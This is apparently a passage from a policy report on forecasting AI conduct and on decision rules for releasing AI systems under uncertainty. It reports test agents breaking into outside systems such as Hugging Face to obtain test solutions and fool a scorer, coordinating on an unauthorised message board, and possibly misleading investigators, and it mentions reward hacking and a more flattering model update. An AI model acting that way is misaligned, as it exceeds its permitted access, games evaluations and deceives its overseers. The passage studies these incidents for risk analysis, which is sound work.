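One well-documented case proves that a behaviour is possible. To estimate how often it happens, we also need to know how many times it could have happened, and the estimate can depend heavily on how we count those opportunities. If, for example, OpenAI started 30,000 agents in its July tests, the 700 that took part in the intrusion were about 2% of them. Compared with the 7 billion records that OpenAI searched, 700 is one in 10 million. Neither figure is a good forecast for the next test, because the agents influenced one another, so it may be more sensible to count the whole intrusion as one event.

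Rates from different organisations are also hard to compare. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The organisations measured different things, so the almost 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure how dangerous their agents were relative to each other. AISI ran a single difficult challenge, deliberately gave every agent internet access and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic searched many kinds of test for successful break-ins.

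Public databases add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. It appears to have two entries for Meta's one incident. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems, while the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that there was no damage. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers break-ins at three organisations in one entry. Someone counting entries would conclude that Meta had twice as many incidents as Anthropic.

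Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. Meta did not name the company its model had hacked or say whether the model had exposed any data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI was unusually generous in giving Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand full transcripts, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

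A company's first explanation can also be wrong. In July, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later found that this was not the main reason. Anthropic at first blamed its break-ins mostly on faulty test arrangements. By September, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, it also blamed recklessness in the models and regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. Forecasts based on the July accounts would have used the wrong causes.

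Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were right, but OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in about a year. OpenAI should have taken their unease much more seriously if they had expressed it only about this update than if they had said the same about all five, in which case it would have been little help in deciding which one to hold back. Security alerts are hard to judge for the same reason, since a large company receives many that turn out to be harmless. But that is a weaker excuse for the decision on 27 June, because the responders had already worked out by then that agents were using an unauthorised message board.

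## The record of expert forecasts

A forecast written down in advance with a date and a probability can't be improved in hindsight. Forecasters have made many such predictions about AI since 2022, and most of those scored so far underestimated how fast AI would improve. Very few were about how AI systems would behave once people were using them.

### The Brier score

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Researchers therefore score forecasts with rules such as the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and result. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

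In 2022, a group of experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Their scores on this question were:

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and announces *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*.

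However, the Brier score is nearly useless for rare disasters. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always gives it exactly that chance will average a score of 0.000999, and one who always calls it impossible will average 0.001. The logarithmic penalty that OpenAI used for its GPT-5.4 forecasts separates the two much better, because it is infinite when an event that was given zero probability happens.

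### Tournaments and surveys

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the first 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI tests, including the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. A general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores together, so the four mistakes are not independent.

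The experts were too optimistic about at least one technology, carbon removal. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either.

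Another group forecast AI progress more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who tended to expect rapid progress. They made their forecasts about a year ahead.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
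| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were fairly accurate on the benchmarks and much less accurate on money and public opinion. The survey caused part of the revenue error by giving an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, as many respondents would have done, still gives only $19 billion.

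### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed the previous 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When leaders promised something in six months, a forecaster who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

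Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters about the future of AI. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July.

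The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

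Todd identifies two mistakes behind the earlier forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also judged gains on low benchmark scores by percentage points rather than by doublings. A rise from 2% to 4% is one doubling, and four more would bring the score to 64%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts after that were more accurate.

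### A forecast revised in three months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes revisions to its forecasts. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

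By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the member of the group who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

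The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median date of February 2027. That date deserves little weight because the model had assigned the present situation a very low probability. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, which better support the revision. However, METR's estimate was itself rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters have corrected one estimate using another, and the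 revised forecast can't yet be checked against what happens.

### Few forecasts of conduct

Nearly all of these forecasts are about what AI can do, when it will be able to do it, or how much money it will make. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what the model will do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The four risk questions in the 2025 survey came closest to this. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models, though those ratings also measured abilities rather than conduct. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

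The forecasting site Metaculus has a few questions about incidents. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (Metaculus, 2024) asked about the last three weeks of 2024. Forecasters gave it a 5% chance, and it didn't happen either. The Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0025, are nearly perfect, but anyone who answered 0% to both questions would have scored even better.

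Questions about dates are more informative. In mid-2025, 14 forecasters answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). Their median date for the first AI break-in to systems outside its designated environment was July 2028, and they gave only a 25% chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic later found break-ins dating back to January 2026. If the January break-in counts under the question's rules, the median was about two and a half years too late.

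An older forecast was probably wrong in the other direction, predicting harm too early. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) asked when somebody would first use an AI agent to do significant real-world harm. The 43 forecasters gave a median of May 2024, but the question was still unresolved a year after that date, although Metaculus may have been slow to resolve it.

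Better data on models' abilities would not have filled the gap. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that hacking benchmarks and expert assessments had already shown that leading models could carry out an attack like the one in July. The exact details were much harder to foresee, and hacking benchmarks measure whether a model can break into a network, not whether it will do so to cheat on a test.

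Some of the most useful questions will also take decades to score. One on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, is *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, about whether people will shut down an AI system because it seeks power. It comes from a study of which questions AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk. Traders put the chance at 66%, but the question may not resolve until 2050.

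AI forecasters could at least answer many more questions about how AI behaves. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to unusual ones. These include conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. An example is "If we release this model to a billion people, how often will it deceive them?" Forecasters have few past answers to learn from for questions like this.

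### Old warnings without dates

People who worry about AI often point to predictions much older than these. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves whatever their goals, unless designers took special care. He suggested that even a chess-playing robot might try to break into other machines. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical problems. One of their examples of it was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.

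Both papers described kinds of behaviour that later appeared. The agents that broke into Hugging Face entered other people's machines to try to learn how to fool a scorer, and fooling a scorer resembles the robot's trick. But neither paper gave a date, a probability or a failure rate. A reader in 2016 could have decided to test for reward hacking because of the warning, but couldn't have used it to estimate how often reward hacking would happen.

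Such predictions are also hard to prove wrong. Chess programs have played far better than any person for many years, and they have not started breaking into computers. Omohundro could fairly reply that a program that can only play chess is not advanced in the relevant sense. But if every well-behaved system counts as not yet advanced enough, good behaviour can never be evidence against the prediction.

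A correct warning is also less impressive when many warnings were made. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, a list so long that almost any incident will match something on it. The warnings from Omohundro and Amodei's group deserve more credit than a random entry on that list, because they were few and came with reasons why the behaviour should arise. Still, people quote these two papers today partly because events have matched them, and warnings that came to nothing are easier to forget. A fair score would need a list of predictions fixed at the time, including the ones that failed.

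The State of AI Report, an investor-run annual review, grades its own predictions as hits, partial hits or misses. The grades can be generous. It predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would cause the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks, but the report could not establish that an attack had prompted an emergency debate. It still graded the prediction "partial", although the attack was the part most important to anyone preparing for one.

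### Whether the errors can be corrected

Expert forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, so forecasters can't correct them just by moving every date forward. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025, reviewed on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. Cotra made new forecasts in January 2026, and by August judged that AI was reaching the chosen milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Lowering every benchmark forecast in response to the 2025 results would have made the 2026 forecasts less accurate.

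The choice of questions can also make forecasts look biased. Cotra notes that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI performance in maths was far ahead of Cotra's forecasts, but AI agents were nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Forecasts on an older set of questions suggest overconfidence more than bias. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions with numerical answers. Progress was faster than the median forecast on eight and slower on the other eight. Only two results fell within the range that forecasters had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. Wider ranges would have helped, but moving every forecast in the same direction would not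 have.

Todd's corrections are more convincing than a general shift because each addresses a specific mistake. They will work as long as progress stays on the faster trend. The AI Futures Project's August model failed because the pace of progress seems to have changed, and correcting for past errors does not protect against another such change.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, who criticised the group's earlier model, recommended plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" instead of relying on such models. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. Both positions are reasonable. A model can show which assumptions a date depends on, and the group noticed its error within three months because it had written down a probability. But a government that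 had planned around the August dates would have had little time to change its plans.

Forecasters have hardly any record on AI conduct. One date that was probably too early, one that was too late and two easy answers of "no" are too few to reveal a bias, let alone measure or correct it. Accuracy on short-term questions about other subjects is no substitute. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100, so a policymaker could not settle the dispute over that probability by listening to whoever had scored best.

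## Decision analysis without reliable probabilities

A company with a finished AI system has to decide whether to release it, even if nobody can say how likely the system is to cause a disaster. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such decisions. These rules can lead to different decisions in the same case, so choosing a rule partly means choosing how cautious to be.

### One release under different rules

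Suppose the company can release the system to everyone at once, use a staged release (widening access in steps, with a check before each one), or hold it back. The system might be benign, cause scattered harm, such as occasional bad medical advice, or cause cascading harm that spreads from one service to another. The table gives an invented payoff for each combination of choice and outcome, counting benefits and harms to everyone affected.

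| | Benign | Scattered harm | Cascading harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 40 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | 80 | 60 | −80 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system is benign, a staged release gains less than a full one because most users have to wait. If the harm is scattered, a staged release does better because the company can fix early problems before most people have access. If the harm cascades, the company can stop the release while the system has few users.

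With known probabilities, the usual method is to compare expected values, multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. To keep the algebra short, leave out scattered harm and let *q* be the probability of a cascade:

Full release: 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* = 100 − 1,100*q*

Staged release: 80(1 − *q*) − 80*q* = 80 − 160*q*

Holding back: 0

Full release is best if *q* is below 20/940, or about 2.1%. Staged release is best from there up to 50%, and holding back is best above 50%.

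People can therefore disagree widely about *q* and still agree on what to do. Someone who puts it at 5% would choose a staged release, and so would someone who puts it at 40%. But the difference between 1% and 3% changes the decision, and forecasters have almost no track record of telling such probabilities apart for AI conduct.

A company that knows nothing about the probabilities might treat all three cases as equally likely. The average payoffs are then −287 for full release, 20 for staged release and 0 for holding back, so it would choose a staged release. But suppose someone splits the cascade case into two, one for banks and one for power grids, each with the same payoffs as before. The averages become −465, −5 and 0, and the company would hold back, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

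Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, uses no probabilities. The company finds the worst payoff for each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs here are −1,000, −80 and 0, so it holds back. Maximin makes sense against an opponent who will bring about the worst case, such as an attacker who studies the system before choosing a target. It makes less sense otherwise, because a company using it would hold back even if a benign system were worth a million and the chance of a cascade were one in a billion.

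Test results may also make no difference to a decision under maximin. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) examines policy choices in which even unlimited data of the available kind would leave a range of possible effects. In these problems, someone using maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data. AI testing can have the same limitation, because a million tests of one agent cannot rule out a cascade among thousands. As long as a cascade remains possible, a company using maximin will hold back deployment however many tests the agents pass.

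Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, is less extreme. Regret is the difference between the payoff the company gets and the best payoff it could have got if it had known which case it was in. The company chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Benign | Scattered harm | Cascading harm | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
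| Staged release | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Holding back | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The company chooses a staged release. Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts the benefits people would miss if the company held back a good system. The economist Charles Manski concentrates on this rule in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) as a way to choose policies when the data only partly reveal their effects.

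However, a small change in one payoff can reverse the choice. If a cascade during a staged release would cost 120 instead of 80, that option's maximum regret rises to 120. Holding back still has a maximum regret of 100, so the company now holds back. The expected-value result changes much less, with staged release now best for any *q* between about 2.2% and 40%. The company would need to know the cost of a contained cascade quite accurately to rely on minimax regret, and it probably has no past cases from which to estimate it.

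In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised another objection, that adding an option nobody chooses can also change the decision. Starting from the original payoffs, we could give the company the further option of building defences against similar systems made by its rivals. The payoff from defences would be −10 if those systems turned out benign or caused only scattered harm, and 50 if they caused cascades. The best payoff in the cascading case is now 50, which raises the maximum regret of a staged release to 130. The maximum regret is 110 for building defences and still 100 for holding back. Adding an option the company rejects has therefore made it switch from a staged release to holding back.

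A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that every rule, "no matter how exotic", is admissible in the problems it studies. Admissibility therefore can't eliminate any rules in those problems, and people have to choose on other grounds, such as how much they mind a disaster compared with a missed benefit.

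### Waiting for information

The table treats the release as a single decision, but a company can often wait and learn more. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to wait and learn matters when one choice is irreversible. For example, a cleared forest can't be restored, so preserving it this year leaves both choices open next year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

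Suppose an irreversible release is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. Its expected value now is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

Now suppose the company can wait a year and find out for certain whether the system is safe. If it is safe, the delay costs 10 in lost benefits, so the release is worth 90. If it is dangerous, the company never releases it and gets 0. The expected value of waiting is

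0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

Waiting can be worthwhile even when a release looks good now. If the chance of disaster were 5%, the expected value would be 45 for releasing immediately and 85.5 for waiting. Releasing immediately is better only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%.

These figures assume a perfect test. If a year of testing would catch 80% of dangerous systems and never reject a safe one, waiting would be worth 61. If it would catch fewer than 19% of them, the company would do better to cancel the release, because too many dangerous systems would pass.

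Waiting works out worst when only real use can reveal whether the system would cause a disaster. After a year the chance of disaster is still 10%, and releasing the system then has an expected value of −19, compared with −10 at the start. This is a realistic problem for AI because some failures appear only when many people or agents interact. A company might learn something if a rival released a similar system in the meantime, but then the rival's users would bear the risk.

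A small trial that the company can reverse may solve this problem. Suppose the company gives the system to 1% of its users for a year, the benefits and harms are also 1% as large, and the trial reveals the truth. A safe system then brings 1 during the trial and 90 afterwards, while a dangerous one costs 10 before the company withdraws it:

0.9 × (1 + 90) − 0.1 × 10 = 80.9

This is almost as good as learning the truth without using the AI at all. The best trial size depends on what the company can learn from the trial.

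| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | −10 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | −19 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 81 |
| Try it on 1% of users and learn the truth | 80.9 |
| Try it on 1% of users, with half of dangerous systems seeming safe | 30.9 |
| Try it on 10% of users and learn the truth | 80 |

If a 1% trial is too small to set off a cascade that a 10% trial would, the larger trial is much better. Small groups in the naming game could mislead similarly. A single small trial may be reassuring only because of its size, which is a reason to widen access in several steps.

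The calculation also depends on being able to withdraw the system. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after an update that made the model more flattering, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A small trial would also be unsafe if a few users could cause the whole disaster, for instance by using the system to make a dangerous virus. In that case, the harm from a 1% trial might be 1,000 instead of 10, and the trial's expected value would fall to −18.1.

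The same idea applies to national strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever path AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. These aims can conflict, because a measure strict enough to prevent a disaster may be hard to undo.

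### Testing a policy in many futures

Real decisions involve many more possibilities than the invented table's three columns. Planning for one likely future can fail even if the planners choose the right general kind of disaster. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that planners did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

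Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing policies in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its purpose as producing better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts don't have to agree on how likely each future is before they start. They test a policy, find the conditions in which it fails, and then discuss whether those conditions are plausible enough to justify changing the policy.

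American officials have used this approach to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. Nobody knows how much drier the river will become, and scientists do not agree on the probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency compared different ways of running the river's reservoirs. Together with an earlier study of the river, it shows how the method works:

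1. Agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties. One goal was to keep Lake Powell, a large reservoir, above 3,500 feet in every month until the end of 2060. Its dam cannot generate power if the water falls below 3,490 feet.
2. Simulate each option in many futures. The agency combined 400 patterns of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, giving 1,200 futures. Some were outside anything in the historical record.
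3. Look for what the failures have in common. An algorithm searched for the measure of river flow that best separated failures from successes, such as the driest single year or the driest ten.
4. Revise the options and test them again. The agency set up a website where people could design and test their own plans. By November 2025 they had created 356, and the website had helped shape parts of one official option.
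5. Set signposts, meaning conditions to monitor, and decide what to do if they occur. The earlier study, from 2012, simulated managers who checked two lake levels and the last five years of river flow. When these fell below set limits, the managers started the next water-saving or water-supply project on a list.

The search for failures showed that under one option, called Supply Driven, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Without needing a probability, officials could therefore expect this option to fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past.

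The Bureau of Reclamation ranks options by robustness, which it defines as the share of futures in which an option meets a goal. Analysts choose the futures to cover a wide range of conditions, not to reflect how likely each one is, so this share is not the probability of success. The agency warns that a percentage risk can mislead when people disagree about which futures to include. Officials may prepare too little if the chosen futures are too mild, or impose unnecessary costs if they are too harsh.

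The ranking also depends on the goal. In the invented AI example, each option meets these goals in a different number of the three cases:

| Goal | Full release | Staged release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose no more than 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lose nothing | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain at least 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A company that wants to lose nothing would hold back, while one that wants to gain at least 50 would choose a staged release. RDM makes this choice visible, but people still have to make it. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether policymakers should follow this approach, which they call robust satisficing, in long-term decisions. Counting futures can reintroduce probabilities unnoticed. If an analyst simulates twice as many dry futures as wet ones, doing well in dry futures counts for twice as much in the ranking.

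Analysts also cannot find a failure in a future they did not simulate. Some experts thought even the Colorado analysis was too optimistic. In Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026), they said that the flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring, and that some of the planned cuts were too small.

In August 2026, the U.S. government adopted operating rules for the Colorado River that cover only 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework for setting later rules. By then both of the river's main reservoirs had reached record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Short-term rules suit this kind of planning because officials can change them as conditions change. But the analysis may not be why the government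 chose short-term rules, since the seven states that share the river had been unable to agree on a long-term deal.

### Attempts on AI policy

AI policymakers have nothing like the Colorado simulation. Engineers know roughly what happens to a reservoir when less water flows in, but nobody has a tested model of how a billion users, their agents and competing companies would respond to a new AI system. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes building one, with simulated governments, companies and users that each follow their own rules. Analysts could then test policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. The proposal is only a sketch, and the model would need a lot of data on how real companies and users behave.

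Mengesha and colleagues applied some of RDM's principles without a simulation. They collected scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. To avoid choosing only the most familiar stories, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each threat. A narrow choice of scenarios has skewed preparations before, when officials relied on an American list of 15 planning scenarios for national emergencies, 12 of which were about terrorism.

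The researchers then rated whether certain government abilities would help in each scenario, and ranked the abilities under five decision rules. The abilities to get institutions to respond and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. If this result holds, a government could start work on both before deciding how cautious to be.

However, the agreement comes partly from how the researchers wrote the rules. Four of the five count an ability if it is at least moderately effective, so they should give similar rankings. The fifth counts only abilities that could stop a crisis, and it gave a very different ranking. Getting institutions to respond met this standard in only 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain a system already in use met it in 32%, the highest share. A government would still have to choose between abilities that are often moderately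 effective and ones that occasionally stop a crisis.

The trial was also very small. The team did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. The researchers do not put much weight on the ranking. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were necessary and had no substitute, so developing only the two highest-ranked would not be enough in such a crisis.

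Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, took almost the opposite approach, searching a huge number of policies for the best ones in a few futures. For political manipulation by AI, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. These can form 2³¹, or about two billion, combinations. An algorithm searched for combinations with a high score on

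*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

*M* is the reduction in harm, *C* is the cost, *D* is public support, and the Greek letters are weights that the user chooses. To estimate *M*, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as though the measures were in force, and a model trained to match public ratings scored how severe and widespread the harm was before and after.

With equal weights, the search selected only a few cheap and popular measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it selected many more. Comparing these results can help policymakers see how their priorities affect the choice, but it doesn't show that a policy is robust. The researchers used only three stories for each kind of harm, so a policy could score well in all three and still fail in a situation they didn't cover. They also measured how harmful the stories seemed to people rather than what the measures would actually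 do.

A single detailed scenario can still expose a weak proposal. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. Passing it shows only that a proposal could work in one future.

AI policymakers could set signposts without waiting for a better forecasting model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to organise scenarios instead of planning around a single date, and tying changes of plan to observable events. Examples of these events include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

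Those signposts concern what AI can do, but companies also need signposts for how it behaves. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the tests continued. The observation would have been much more useful if the company had decided beforehand that seeing such a board would require it to stop the tests. An observation that requires a response chosen in advance is called a trigger.

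### When the worst case dominates

Expected value is hard to use if there is no clear limit to how bad a disaster could be, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change in 2009. A distribution of possible losses has a fat tail if the probabilities of extreme losses fall slowly as the losses get larger. Suppose the chance of losing 10 is one in 10, of losing 100 is one in 100, of losing 1,000 is one in 1,000, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the chances of those losses are instead one in 100, one in 10,000, one in a million, and so on, the total never exceeds 0.12.

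Weitzman argued that limited data can create a fat tail even when the underlying process doesn't have one. Let *y* be the logarithm of people's future consumption divided by their consumption today. In a standard economic model, the value of one extra unit of future consumption is proportional to

E[exp(−η*y*)]

where E is the average over possible futures and η measures how much more an extra unit is worth to people when they are poor. If *y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, this average is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from limited data, their uncertainty about *y* follows a distribution with fatter tails, called Student's *t*. As *y* falls towards ruin, its probability shrinks too slowly to offset the exponential growth in exp(−η*y*). The average is then infinite, which implies that people should give up almost everything today to protect a small amount of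 consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

The same problem can affect the AI decision even without infinities. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a cascade and no scattered harm. The expected value is 89 for full release and 78.4 for staged release, so full release is better. Now suppose one cascade in a hundred would be a thousand times worse, with a loss of a million. The chance of this is only one in 10,000, but it reduces the expected value of full release to −10.9. If staged release still limits the loss to 80, staged release is now much better.

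The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on extreme assumptions, including that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having nothing. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinite result disappears if that value has an upper limit. Society also faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend nearly all its resources on preventing each one.

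Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen. In the AI example, if no cascade could cause a loss of more than 100,000, full release would be worth 79.1 and again be slightly better than staged release. A company would have to justify choosing 100,000 instead of a million, with no past disasters of that size as evidence.

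This is a good reason to check whether each option limits the size of the worst loss as well as its probability. Halving the chance of the million-point cascade would still leave it contributing 50 points to the expected loss from full release. Stopping the system before the cascade spread could remove nearly all of that loss. But the case for a staged release depends on how strong the evidence is that the company could stop the system in time.

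### The precautionary principle

Many environmental agreements deal with uncertain threats through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty.

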